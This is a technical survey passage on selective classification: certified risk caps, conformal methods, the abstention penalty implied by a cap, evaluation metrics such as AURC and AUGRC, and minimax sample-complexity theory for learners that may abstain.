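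*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the same problem as hypothesis testing. The user lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the held-out data. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that the selective risk exceeds the cap α. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the risk were exactly α. For example, if α = 0.15 and the model makes 130 errors on the 1,000 examples it answers at a given threshold, the p-value is about 0.04.

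Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so the p-values need a correction. The experiment on ImageNet photographs used 1,001 thresholds and δ = 0.1. With these settings, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0001, and the threshold in the example fails. Fixed-sequence testing instead goes through the thresholds from most to least cautious and stops at the first p-value above δ. The threshold in the example passes this test if every more cautious threshold did.

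A few early mistakes can end such a sequence. If the model answers 25 examples at a given threshold, that threshold passes with one error (p = 0.093) and fails with two (p = 0.25). Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow several starting points, with δ divided among them. All certified thresholds meet the cap simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the user can pick the one with the highest coverage. To impose several limits at once, the user computes a p-value for each limit at each threshold and takes the largest.

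### Conformal methods

Conformal methods assume only exchangeability, which means that the held-out examples and the new input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use this to cap joint error. The classifier answers a new input if

(1 + E) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of held-out examples and E counts the errors among those whose risk score is no higher than the new input's. The 1 treats the new input as an error, since nobody knows its label yet. With 999 examples and a cap of 2 per cent, the classifier answers as long as E is 19 or less.

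This guarantee holds only on average over possible held-out samples, so it is weaker than the guarantees above. If the scores have no ties and the classifier's error at full coverage is well above the cap, the true joint error in this example has a mean of 2 per cent and a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. Slightly under half of all samples would therefore give a classifier whose true joint error exceeds the cap.

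Bai and Jin also cap the average loss per answer at α in a batch of m new inputs. They compute an e-value for each input, a non-negative number whose product with the unknown loss averages at most 1, so a large e-value is evidence of a small loss. The procedure finds the largest number τ such that at least τ inputs have e-values of m/(ατ) or more, and answers those inputs. Bai and Jin recommend the joint-error cap when total harm must stay within a fixed limit but a few risky answers are acceptable, and the per-answer cap when only low-risk cases should be answered.

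A cap on risk and a floor on coverage can contradict each other. In the previous section's uniform example, selective risk at coverage 0.8 is 0.2, so no classifier can answer 80 per cent of inputs with 10 per cent errors. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) avoids this conflict by answering with a set of labels, such as "3 or 8". One threshold selects enough inputs to meet the coverage floor, and another widens the sets until few enough of them miss the true label to meet the risk cap. The exact variant, SCRC-T, recomputes the thresholds for each new input, while SCRC-I computes them once and so takes less computation. The two variants performed almost identically on two public datasets.

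Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, bound risk, coverage and utility together, where utility is the value of the answers minus c for each abstention. The user has to supply c, so the units problem remains, but the certificate can be used to check whether a classifier that meets the limits on risk and coverage is worth running at a proposed value of c. If no threshold qualifies, the algorithm returns "infeasible". On the COCO image-segmentation data, it extended the range of certifiable coverage by 22 percentage points over a method that uses Hoeffding's inequality, but the Hoeffding method did better on another dataset, ADE20K.

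| Method | What it certifies | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Selective risk below a cap | Probability at least 1 − δ |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | One or more chosen risks below their caps | Probability at least 1 − δ |
| Bai and Jin | Joint error, or average loss per answer in a batch, below a cap | On average |
| Xu and colleagues | Coverage above a floor and risk of the label sets below a cap | On average (SCRC-T) or with high probability (SCRC-I) |
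| Yu and Liu | Selective risk, coverage, and utility at a given c | All together with probability at least 1 − δ |

### The price behind a cap

Choosing a cap also implies a penalty for abstaining, which can be estimated from results on a test set. Geifman and El-Yaniv ran their algorithm on a neural network with 93.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They chose the thresholds on about 5,000 images and tested them on another 5,000. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

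| Cap on risk | Images answered | Errors | Selective risk | Error rate among the added answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,928 | 36 | 0.92% | |
| 2% | 4,233 | 63 | 1.49% | 27/305 = 0.09 |
| 3% | 4,483 | 117 | 2.61% | 54/250 = 0.22 |
| 4% | 4,659 | 177 | 3.80% | 60/176 = 0.34 |
| 5% | 4,798 | 233 | 4.86% | 56/139 = 0.40 |
| 6% | 4,892 | 280 | 5.72% | 47/94 = 0.50 |

The last column is the slope of joint error against coverage, which the previous section showed to be the penalty c. Preferring the 2 per cent cap to its neighbours in the table implies a c between 0.09 and 0.22, which treats one error as being as bad as about 5 to 11 abstentions. A hospital can ask its doctors whether they agree with that ratio. If they would review as many as 20 scans to prevent one error, c is 0.05 and the 2 per cent cap is too loose. The 5 per cent cap implies a c between 0.40 and 0.50, roughly nine times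 the 0.05 that someone would get by reading the cap itself as c.

If the classifier's confidences are accurate, the penalty is 1 minus the confidence threshold. Otherwise the user has to estimate it by counting errors near the threshold, and the counts are small. With 27 errors in 305 answers, the estimate of 0.09 could be off by about 0.03 either way.

All six test risks are below their caps, but the paper's certified bounds are tighter than those its formula gives. At the 2 per cent cap, the classifier answered 4,241 of the images used to choose the threshold and got 68 wrong. The paper reports a bound of 1.99 per cent for this case, but the formula gives about 2.5 per cent with δ = 0.001 and 13 steps. Anyone who wants the stated 99.9 per cent confidence should expect lower coverage than the table shows.

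### When errors have different prices

El-Yaniv and Wiener mention refinements of the cost model that use separate penalties for false positives and false negatives. Let a be the penalty for a false positive, b the penalty for a false negative, c the penalty for abstaining and p the probability that the input is positive. The average penalty is a(1 − p) for answering "positive" and bp for answering "negative". The best rule is to answer "negative" if p is below c/b, answer "positive" if p is above 1 − c/a, and abstain in between.

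Suppose the penalty is 1 for a missed disease, 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.05 for abstaining. The classifier then answers "healthy" if the probability of disease is below 0.05, answers "ill" if it is above 0.75, and abstains in between. If the two errors have penalties a and b, abstaining is worthwhile only if its penalty c is below ab/(a + b), which is 0.167 here and 0.5 when both errors have a penalty of 1.

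The penalty for abstaining can be higher for one class than the other. If the penalty for delay is 0.1 for an ill patient and 0.05 for a healthy one, the lower cut-off barely moves, to 0.053, but the upper one falls to 0.6. The classifier calls more patients ill because the penalty for making an ill patient wait is higher.

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that accuracy alone often misleads when classes are imbalanced, since a classifier can neglect a rare class and still have a low average error. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, study the balanced error instead. They average the selective risks of groups of classes and add c for each abstention. On a version of ImageNet with many rare classes, Chow's rule did far better on the common classes than on the rare ones.

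The balanced error gives more weight to a mistake in a small group. Suppose there are two groups, each with one class, and the classifier answers on common-class inputs that make up 72 per cent of all inputs and rare-class inputs that make up 8 per cent, and abstains on the rest. Each group's error rate has a weight of one half in the balanced error, so a mistake on a rare-class input counts nine times as much as one on a common-class input. For an input that is common with probability 0.8 and rare with probability 0.2, answering "common" has an expected weighted error of 1.25 and answering "rare" has one of 0.56, so "rare" is the better answer even though the input is four times as likely to be common.

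The optimal classifier abstains when this weighted cost exceeds c plus a correction that depends on which group the input probably belongs to. The correction is needed because each additional answer in a group increases the number of answers that the group's errors are divided by. As a result, no fixed threshold on the largest class probability is optimal. Narasimhan and colleagues estimate the weights and corrections from held-out data without retraining the classifier, and with two groups they need to search for only one number.

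They report the area under the curve of balanced error against the share of abstentions, where lower is better. Their method reduced this area from 0.509 with Chow's rule to 0.292 on CIFAR-100, from 0.409 to 0.205 on ImageNet, and from 0.131 to 0.108 on iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs. A simpler method, Chow's rule on a network trained with a balanced loss, achieved much of the gain, scoring 0.359, 0.213 and 0.111 respectively. Plain Chow's rule was still the best on ordinary error.

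### Comparing systems without a price

Researchers who compare confidence scores without a particular user in mind have no specific penalty to apply. They usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) from the previous section. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) recommend the area under the joint-error curve instead. They call joint error "generalized risk", so they abbreviate this area as AUGRC. In the uniform example, the AURC is 1/8 and the AUGRC is 1/12.

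The two areas weight errors differently. Let G be the share of inputs with lower confidence than a given input. The classifier answers that input at every coverage from 1 − G to 1, so an error on it adds to joint error over a range of length G, and its weight in the AUGRC is G. Selective risk divides joint error by coverage φ, so the error's weight in the AURC is the integral of 1/φ over the same range, which *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) shows is −ln(1 − G). At median confidence, the weights are 0.5 in the AUGRC and 0.69 in the AURC. At the 99th percentile, they are 0.99 and 4.6, and the AURC weight grows without limit as G approaches 1.

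According to *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026), an error on the j-th most confident of N test inputs adds (1/j + … + 1/N)/N to the AURC. The ten digits of the first section, with errors at positions 6, 9 and 10, have an AURC of 0.096 and an AUGRC of 0.080. Moving the error from position 6 to position 1 would raise the AURC to 0.324 and the AUGRC to 0.130.

The penalised loss gives another reason to prefer the AUGRC to the AURC. At coverage φ the loss is the joint error plus c(1 − φ), so its average over all coverages is the AUGRC plus c/2. Since c/2 is the same for every system, the AUGRC ranks systems by their average penalised loss for any value of c, which the AURC does not do. When some coverages are irrelevant to the user, Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant ones.

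For 0/1 errors, Traub and colleagues derive

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²,

where acc is accuracy at full coverage and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Improving either quantity with the other held fixed always lowers the AUGRC. The AURC can get worse when both improve. On CIFAR-10, it ranked one confidence score above another that had higher accuracy and a better ordering, because the better system had a few very confident errors. Many of those images were ambiguous or had wrong labels, so the AURC may amplify label noise.

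In a comparison of 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. The rankings were stable over 500 resamplings of the test data, so the choice of test images probably does not explain the changes. AURC suits some users better, such as those who will answer only the safest tenth of inputs. They care most about very confident errors, which no reasonable threshold removes.

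The AURC remains common, often in rescaled form. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) subtracts the AURC of an oracle that ranks every correct answer ahead of every wrong one, then divides by the difference between the full-coverage error and the oracle's AURC. A score of 0 means a perfect ordering and 1 means a random one. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses the same scale for identifying molecules from mass spectra. In the uniform example, ranking by the true risks scores 0.42, because knowing the exact probability that each answer is wrong isn't enough to identify the wrong answers. Traub and colleagues object that rescaling leaves the weights on confident errors unchanged.

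Published AURC values also depend on how people compute them. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area under the risk-coverage curve by the width of its coverage grid, which gives slightly larger values than the plain integral. It also warns that pooling the predictions from several training runs can give a quite different AURC from averaging the AURCs of the separate runs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends the AURC to systems with two confidence scores and uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage, so the result is an optimistic bound.

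When errors differ in cost, the AURC and the AUGRC are not enough if they only count errors. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems with errors at the same confidence ranks have the same AURC, even if only one of them makes its expensive errors with high confidence. The AURC can even rank the system with the lower utility as better. Suppose two cheque readers each read ten cheques and make one error. The first loses 10 dollars on its third most confident cheque, and the second loses 10,000 dollars on its ninth. The AURC and the AUGRC both rank the second reader as better, although it loses more money at full coverage. Replacing the 0/1 error with the loss in dollars corrects the ranking, but again requires the costs of errors.

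## How many examples does learning take when the labels are clean?

To follow Chow's rule, a learner has to estimate r(x) from examples. The simplest case is clean labels, where some classifier in a known class is always right. The learner is then uncertain only because it has too few examples to rule out the wrong classifiers. When it is unsure about an input, it can abstain and incur a smaller penalty than it would for an error.

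In the class of cut-offs on a line, each classifier answers "positive" at or above some value. If the examples are 2 and 5, both negative, and 9, positive, then every cut-off above 5 and up to 9 fits them. The classifiers that fit all the examples form the version space. Here they disagree only on inputs strictly between 5 and 9, so a learner could sensibly abstain only there.

The usual measure of a class's richness is its VC dimension, v, the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs have v = 1, because no cut-off makes the smaller of two points positive and the larger negative. Intervals, which are positive inside and negative outside, have v = 2. Straight lines dividing a plane have v = 3.

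*Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) sets the penalty at 1 for an abstention and K = 1/(1 − t) for an error. The minimax risk is the smallest expected penalty per input that a learner can guarantee after n examples, whatever the distribution and true classifier.

### No gain up to t = 1/2

When t is at most 1/2, the penalty c is at least 1/2, so with two labels abstaining is no better than a coin flip. If v is at most n + 1, the minimax risk lies between K·v/(4e(n + 1)) and K·v/(n + 1), where e is about 2.72. For lines in a plane at t = 0.5, the upper bound after 10,000 examples is 0.0006 abstentions per input.

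A learner that never abstains has a loss of K times its error rate at every threshold t, so its loss keeps growing like K·v/n above t = 1/2. Jiang calls the ratio of this loss to the loss with abstention the abstention gain. It can't exceed K/2, because the two losses are equal at K = 2, and raising K further increases the first in proportion to K without reducing the second.

### Never making an error

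At t = 1 an error is as bad as infinitely many abstentions. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this case perfect learning, and their strategy is to answer only where all the classifiers in the version space agree. The true classifier is always in the version space, so any answer they all agree on is right.

No other strategy that guarantees zero error has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers an input on which two surviving classifiers disagree. Its answer contradicts at least one of them, and that classifier could be the true one. If the distribution also gives that input a small positive probability, the strategy will make errors after some samples, so it doesn't guarantee zero error.

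For a finite class of N classifiers, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at least

1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 100 classifiers, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bracketed term is 69.3 + 3.0 = 72.3. The classifier therefore answers at least 99.3 per cent of inputs, all of them correctly.

The proof considers every subset of the class whose members all agree on less than a share 1 − ε of the inputs. All members of such a subset can fit n examples only if every example falls where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. There are at most 2ᴺ subsets, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 2ᴺ(1 − ε)ⁿ, and setting this to δ gives the bound. The bound contains N where ordinary learning has ln N because the proof counts subsets instead of classifiers. For a learner that answers every input, the guaranteed error rate with the same confidence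 is at most (ln 100 + ln 20)/10,000 = 0.076 per cent.

Some dependence on N is unavoidable. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider a class in which each classifier marks a single point as positive, so a negative example rules out at most one classifier. For 100 such classifiers and 10,000 examples, there is a distribution on which coverage is at most 99.88 per cent with probability at least 0.05.

For 100 classifiers, the guarantees limit the loss per input to at most 0.00076K for answering everything and at most 0.0072 for abstaining on every disagreement. Answering everything therefore has the better guarantee when K is below 9.5 (t = 0.895), and abstaining has the better one above that. El-Yaniv and Wiener also study a mixture that answers disputed inputs with some fixed probability. Its loss is a weighted average of the other two, so under a fixed penalty it never beats both. To do better, a learner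 has to choose which disputed inputs to answer and which to abstain on.

For infinite classes, the strategy can fail however many examples it sees. El-Yaniv and Wiener place two circular arcs in a plane, bulging towards each other, and spread the inputs evenly along them. A straight line between the arcs gives the right labels. After any number of examples, the region that all surviving lines label positive is a polygon with its corners on one arc. The arc curves outward between the corners, so it meets the polygon only at the corners, which have probability zero. The same happens on the other arc, so the classifier abstains on everything, even though v is only 3. A learner that always answers can keep its expected error to 0.03 per cent after 10,000 examples.

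That distribution is an unfavorable case. When the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions in d dimensions, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that the share of abstentions falls as (ln n)^(d²)/n, times a factor that depends on δ. The exponent d² makes the guarantee weak in practice. With a million examples, (ln n)^(d²)/n is about 0.04 in two dimensions and far above 1 in three, before counting the constants.

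The strategy is easy to run for linear classifiers even though the version space is infinite. The learner adds the new input to the examples as a positive and checks whether any linear classifier fits them all, then does the same with the input as a negative. If both labels fit, it abstains. With clean labels, this check can also improve any other abstention rule, because when all the classifiers that fit the examples agree on an input, their prediction is certain to be correct and there is no need to abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener used it to improve the risk-coverage curve of the common rule that abstains near the decision boundary.

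### The star number

The star number, unlike the VC dimension, explains why cut-offs are easy to learn without errors while lines in a plane are impossible to learn that way. Hanneke and Yang (2014) introduced it in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, which studies learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Given a reference classifier, a set of points forms a star if, for each point, the class contains a classifier that differs from the reference at that point and at no other point in the set. The star number, s, is the size of the largest star. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it roughly as the number of "singletons" that fit inside the class.

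Cut-offs have a star number of 2. Moving a reference cut-off can flip the label of the nearest point on either side, but flipping a point further away also flips the nearer ones. Intervals have an infinite star number, because a small enough interval can pick out any single point from any finite set. If the intervals must be at least 0.1 wide and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, Hanneke and Yang's bounds put the star number between 20 and 22, while v is still 2. The star number is never below v, since a class that can label a set of points in every way can also flip them one at a time.

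When errors are forbidden, the minimax risk is the share of abstentions. Jiang shows that it lies between s/(2e(n + 1)) and s/(n + 1) when the star number s is at most n + 1. This holds for every class except the trivial ones, in which any two classifiers agree everywhere or nowhere. Cut-offs have a star number of 2, so a learner needs to abstain on at most 0.2 per cent of inputs on average after 999 examples. If the star number is infinite, then however large n is, some distribution forces abstention on at least 18 per cent of inputs.

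### The leave-one-out game

Between t = 1/2 and t = 1, the learner has to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Jiang reduces the problem to a game on n + 1 points. An adversary labels the points with some classifier from the class. The learner sees every label except one, and either predicts the hidden label or abstains. The game hides each point's label in turn and adds up the penalties. Since a new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, the total divided by n + 1 is an upper bound on the minimax risk, and it is at most 2e times that risk.

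The possible labellings of the points form a graph, in which two labellings are joined if they differ at exactly one point. When one label is hidden, either the remaining labels determine it or two joined labellings remain possible, and the learner doesn't know which is correct. If the adversary picks these two labellings with probabilities p and q, abstaining adds p + q to the expected loss, and giving the more likely label adds K times the smaller of p and q. The learner's best choice again follows Chow's rule, with r(x) equal to the smaller probability divided by p + q.

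If the class can label three points in every way, the eight labelings are the corners of a cube. The adversary picks one uniformly at random, so each hidden label is equally likely to be either value. At K = 10, a learner that must answer has an expected loss of 5 on each point, or 15 in total, while a learner that can abstain loses 3. Abstaining reduces the loss by the same factor, K/2, for a cube of any dimension.

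Now suppose the class has a default labelling and 100 exceptions, each of which flips one point. The dots form a star with the default in the middle. At K = 10, the adversary's best choice is the default with probability 9/109 and each exception with probability 1/109. When one label is hidden and all the others match the default, the hidden label is the exception with probability 1/10. This equals the abstention penalty c, so abstaining is no better than answering with the default. The total penalty is 1,000/109, or about 9.2. Without the option to abstain it is 1,000/101, or about 9.9, so the option reduces the penalty by a factor of only 1.08.

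On a cube, the learner knows nothing about the hidden label, so abstaining avoids the expected loss of a blind guess. On a star, it already has an answer that is very probably right, and abstaining on all hundred points to avoid one error would incur far too large a total penalty.

### Panel systems

Most classes contain both cubes and stars, and Jiang's panel system includes both shapes as special cases. The system has two rows of boxes. Each lower box holds a set of k − 1 points, and each upper box holds a set of k points. A line connects a lower box to an upper box whenever the upper set is the lower set plus one point. If a is the smallest number of lines leaving any lower box and b is the smallest number reaching any upper box, the value of the system is the smaller of a and (K − 1)b.

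A class shatters the system if it has a reference labelling such that, for every box in either row, some classifier in the class differs from that labelling at exactly the points in the box. In the table, the first system is a star and the last is the middle of a ten-dimensional cube.

| Lower row | Upper row | a | b | Value at K = 4 | Value at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The empty set | 100 single points | 100 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
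| 4 single points | Their 6 pairs | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 single points | Their 4,950 pairs | 99 | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Sets of 4 out of 10 points | Sets of 5 out of 10 points | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

Let π be the largest value of any panel system that the class shatters on at most n + 1 points. For t of 1/2 or more, Jiang proves that the minimax risk of a nontrivial class lies between

π / (4e(n + 1)) and 4π / (n + 1).

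The lower bound comes from an adversary that makes each lower set K − 1 times as probable as each upper set. If the truth is one of the two ends of a line, the upper end has probability 1/K = c. Abstaining and choosing the more likely end then have the same expected penalty, c, so the learner cannot do better than c on any line. When a and b are large, there are many lines for few boxes. For the upper bound, Jiang starts from an arbitrary adversary, cuts its probabilities into layers with two levels each, and picks a dense layer. Deleting the dots with too few lines leaves a panel system, and these steps lose at most a factor of 4 in total.

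The value π is at least half of v and at most s, with all three capped at n + 1. The two bounds on the risk differ by a factor of 16e, or about 43, so the theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with K and with the class, but is too loose to determine how many a particular project needs.

### How much abstaining saves

The gain is of order K·v/π once n exceeds v. Abstaining removes nearly all of the extra loss from errors if the best panel systems keep the same value as K rises, as in the last row of the table, but almost none if their value rises in proportion to K, as in the third row.

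| Class | VC dimension | π grows like | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on a line | 1 | 1 | Order K |
| Parities of D bits | D | D | Exactly K/2 |
| Dictators on p features | About log₂ p | K log p / log K | Order log K |
| Monotone conjunctions on D attributes | D | K·D / log K | Order log K |
| Unions of up to k intervals | 2k | k·K | Constant |
| Boxes in d dimensions | At most 2d | d·K | Constant |
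| Linear classifiers in d ≥ 2 dimensions | At most d + 1 | d·K | Constant |

For cut-offs, the possible labellings of a row of points form a path, since moving the cut-off past one point flips one label. Each labelling therefore has at most two neighbours, so the loss in the game is at most 2 for any K. A parity labels an input by whether the number of ones among some chosen bits is odd. Either the examples determine the label of a new input, or exactly half of the parities consistent with the examples give each label, so an undetermined label is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

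Linear classifiers behave like stars. If points lie along a parabola in a plane, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. In d dimensions, linear classifiers can separate any set of up to d/2 points on a suitable curve from the others, which gives a panel system whose value is about (K − 1)d/2. The disputed region is large, but the obvious answer is right almost everywhere in it, so a learner does about as well by answering as by abstaining. This happens only with many examples. Jiang's constant-gain result for linear classifiers requires n + 1 to be at least (d + 1)K, which is 1,010 for 100 dimensions at t = 0.9. When n + 1 is at most v, every class has a gain of at least K/(2e).

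Dictators and monotone conjunctions fall in between. A dictator copies one of p features or always outputs "negative". A monotone conjunction outputs "positive" when every attribute on some list is present. Large panel systems need many labellings, and these classes have too few. Jiang proves that a system of value (K − 1)j needs at least K^(j/2) labellings, so the p + 1 dictators can only reach a j of about 2 log p / log K, where the log K in the denominator is the gain.

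These are rates for large K. Jiang's lower bound on the gain for cut-offs is K/(8e). At t = 0.9 this is below 1, so the proof shows only that the gain is between 1 and 5. At t = 0.99 it shows that the gain is between 4.6 and 50.

One of Jiang's examples shows how a good learner handles a disputed region. Suppose a factory makes parts in batches of 20, and at most three batches contain any faulty parts. The learner abstains on a new part if it has seen a faulty one from the same batch, and otherwise answers "sound". At K = 10, the learner does worst on a batch with a single faulty part. Hiding that part leads to an error, with a penalty of 10, and hiding any of the other 19 leads to an abstention, with a penalty of 1, so the batch's total penalty is 29. In the leave-one-out game, the total over three batches is therefore at most 87. A learner that always answers can be forced to a total of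 300, because the 60 parts in the three batches form a cube. A learner that abstains wherever the surviving classifiers disagree reaches 1,000 if the game has 1,000 parts and all are sound, because any hidden part could still be faulty.

All of these losses are averages over samples. If a bound has to hold with probability 1 − δ, Jiang finds that the loss times n grows by two terms. The first is of order ln(1/δ), and the second is the smaller of s and K ln(1/δ), with s capped at n. The second term comes from rare inputs that the examples missed. A learner can answer on these inputs and risk a loss of order K ln(1/δ)/n, or abstain on all of them and incur a loss of about s/n. At t = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, K ln(1/δ) is 46, so, ignoring constants, abstaining gives the smaller loss for classes with a star number s below about 46. For some classes with heavily penalized errors, no single learner is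 close to the best at every δ.

### Arbitrary facts

Suppose each question has a yes-or-no answer, and knowing one answer doesn't help the learner predict another, as with the birthdays of strangers ("Was she born in an odd month?"). The class contains every possible assignment of answers to questions. The best learner memorises the examples and, for K of 2 or more, abstains on every question it hasn't seen. Its risk is then the probability that a new question was not among the examples, known as the missing mass. A learner that always answers has to guess on those questions, with an average penalty of K/2 each.

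The gain is therefore exactly K/2 for any number of examples. It is 1 at t = 0.5, 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9, three thresholds that researchers have proposed for testing language models. The same ratio holds for each fixed distribution of questions. Unlike the results for other classes, this one has no unknown constants.

The Good–Turing method estimates the missing mass as the share of examples that appeared exactly once. If 200 of 1,000 examples are questions that appeared only once, about 20 per cent of new questions will be unseen. The memorising learner then scores 0.8 on average at every threshold t from 0.5 up. The guesser also scores 0.8 at t = 0.5, but 0.6 at t = 0.75 and 0 at t = 0.9.

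### Why neither dimension gives the rate

Jiang shows that no combination of the VC dimension v and the star number s determines the value of the leave-one-out game for t between 1/2 and 1, although v determines it up to t = 1/2 and s determines it at t = 1. The proof uses pairs of classes that have the same v and the same s. In one such pair, both classes label 35 points and have v = 4 and s = 35. The first allows any labels on three of the points and at most one positive among the other 32. The second allows at most four positives anywhere. At K = 8, the first class is a three-dimensional cube combined with one star, and its game has value 3 + 6.6 = 9.6. The second class's game has a value between 16 and 32, because any four of its points can be positive at once. The gap widens with v and K. With v and K both at 100 and enough points, the value for the second class is at least 25 times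 the value for the first.

A more refined measure of the class wouldn't help either if it ignored the sample size. Suppose a large network in which every point has many neighbours and every loop is very long, and let the class contain every classifier that marks as positive no points, one point or two neighbouring points. Any small set of points contains no complete loop, so the links among them form trees, and every tree has a point with at most one link. This limits the value of a panel system on those points to K − 1 (for K of 3 or more). On the whole network, the single points and linked pairs form a panel system with b = 2 and a value of 2(K − 1). The class gets harder only once the sample is larger than the loops, which can be as long as we like. If linked groups of v points replace the pairs, the value grows by a factor of about v or K − 1, whichever is smaller, instead of 2.

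Jiang concludes that any formula of the form D/n, with D fixed for each class and threshold, must be wrong for some class by a factor that grows with K. The upper and lower constants in such a formula provably differ by a factor of at least K/(2e), which is 18 at t = 0.99 but only 1.8 at t = 0.9. The VC dimension is still a useful guide at moderate thresholds. Abstaining improves the rate by at most a factor of K/2, so at t = 0.9 the rate without abstention, K·v/n, overstates the rate with abstention by at most a factor of 5, ignoring the constant factors already in that rate.

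## Does abstaining speed up learning from noisy labels?

With clean labels, a learner that answers every input can bring its error rate down to order v/n after n examples, where v is the VC dimension of its class. Many real labels are noisy, as when two doctors label the same scan differently, and the class may contain no classifier that is always right. Theorists then judge a learner by its excess risk, which is its error rate minus that of the best classifier in the class, written f*. If f* gets 20 per cent of inputs wrong and the learner gets 23 per cent wrong, the excess risk is 0.03.

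The obvious method, empirical risk minimisation, picks the classifier with the fewest errors on the examples. Its excess risk is of order √(v/n) on any distribution, and no learner that always answers can guarantee a better rate without further assumptions. At this slow rate, halving the excess risk takes four times as many examples, whereas with clean labels it takes only about twice as many.

### Two classifiers that look equally good

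Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, illustrate the problem with a single input that appears repeatedly. Suppose its label is positive with probability either 0.51 or 0.49, and the learner doesn't know which. One of the two possible classifiers is wrong 49 per cent of the time and the other 51 per cent. Choosing the better one with 95 per cent probability takes about 6,800 labels. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 it takes a hundred times as many, because the number of labels needed to detect a gap of ε grows as 1/ε².

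The slow rate can also arise when every input has one fixed label. Suppose no input ever appears twice, 51 per cent of inputs are positive, and the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative". The learner again has to tell 0.51 from 0.49. This class is misspecified, meaning that it doesn't contain the classifier that labels every input correctly. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that misspecification alone can force the slow rate.

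In both examples, two classifiers have almost the same error rate and disagree on every input. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, trace the slow rate to such pairs. If two classifiers disagree on a share D of inputs, only those inputs affect which of them is better. A learner can therefore estimate the difference in their error rates to within order √(vD/n), ignoring logarithms and a smaller term of order v/n. When all the near-best classifiers agree on nearly all inputs, D is small and learning is fast.

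One way to rule out the bad pairs is to assume that the Bayes classifier is in the class and that every r(x) is at most (1 − h)/2 for some h above 0. Each disagreement with the Bayes classifier then adds at least h to the expected error on that input, so a near-best classifier can't disagree with it often. The excess risk falls to order v/(nh), up to a logarithm. Both assumptions are hard to check in practice.

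### A price just under one half

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy drop both assumptions and let the learner abstain instead. The price of an abstention is c = 1/2 − p, where p is now a discount and not a probability. They give a learner whose penalised loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, exceeds the error rate of f* by at most order

(v ln(n/v) + ln(1/δ)) / (np).

This holds on every distribution, for any p above 0. The learner incurs a penalty of c for each abstention, while f* never abstains and is penalized only for its errors. In the example with one input, the abstention penalty of 0.49 equals the better classifier's expected loss, so the learner can match that classifier without any labels by always abstaining.

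The algorithm has five steps:

1. Split the examples into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the classifier with the fewest errors, ĝ.
3. Keep every classifier f whose error rate on that half is close to ĝ's. The allowance is of order α√D + α², where D is the share of the half on which f and ĝ disagree and α² is (v ln(n/v) + ln(1/δ))/n.
4. For each f kept, build a classifier that gives the common answer where f and ĝ agree and abstains where they disagree.
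5. On the second half, choose the built classifier with the lowest penalised loss.

Pairing ĝ with itself gives a classifier that never abstains, so the learner abstains only if doing so lowers the loss on the second half of the data. For penalties below 1/4, the algorithm uses the classifier it would choose at a penalty of 1/4.

The gain comes from a short piece of arithmetic. With two labels, exactly one of f and ĝ is right wherever they disagree, so their errors there add up to D. Let E be the share of inputs on which they agree and are both wrong. Their error rates R(f) and R(ĝ) then add up to 2E + D, and the combined classifier has the loss

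E + (1/2 − p) D = (R(f) + R(ĝ))/2 − pD.

Suppose ĝ misclassifies 20 per cent of inputs, f misclassifies 21 per cent, and they disagree on 10 per cent. With a penalty of 0.4 for abstaining, the combined classifier loses 0.205 − 0.01 = 0.195, less than either loses alone.

Every classifier that the algorithm keeps has an excess risk of at most order α√D, plus a smaller term, where D is now the largest disagreement among them. Averaging the excess risks of two of them and subtracting the saving pD from abstaining leaves at most kα√D − pD for some constant k. This expression is largest when √D = kα/(2p), where it equals k²α²/(4p), which is of the order of the fast rate, α²/p. The learner loses little by not knowing which classifier is best if the near-best ones disagree on few inputs, and abstaining saves more than that loss if they disagree on many.

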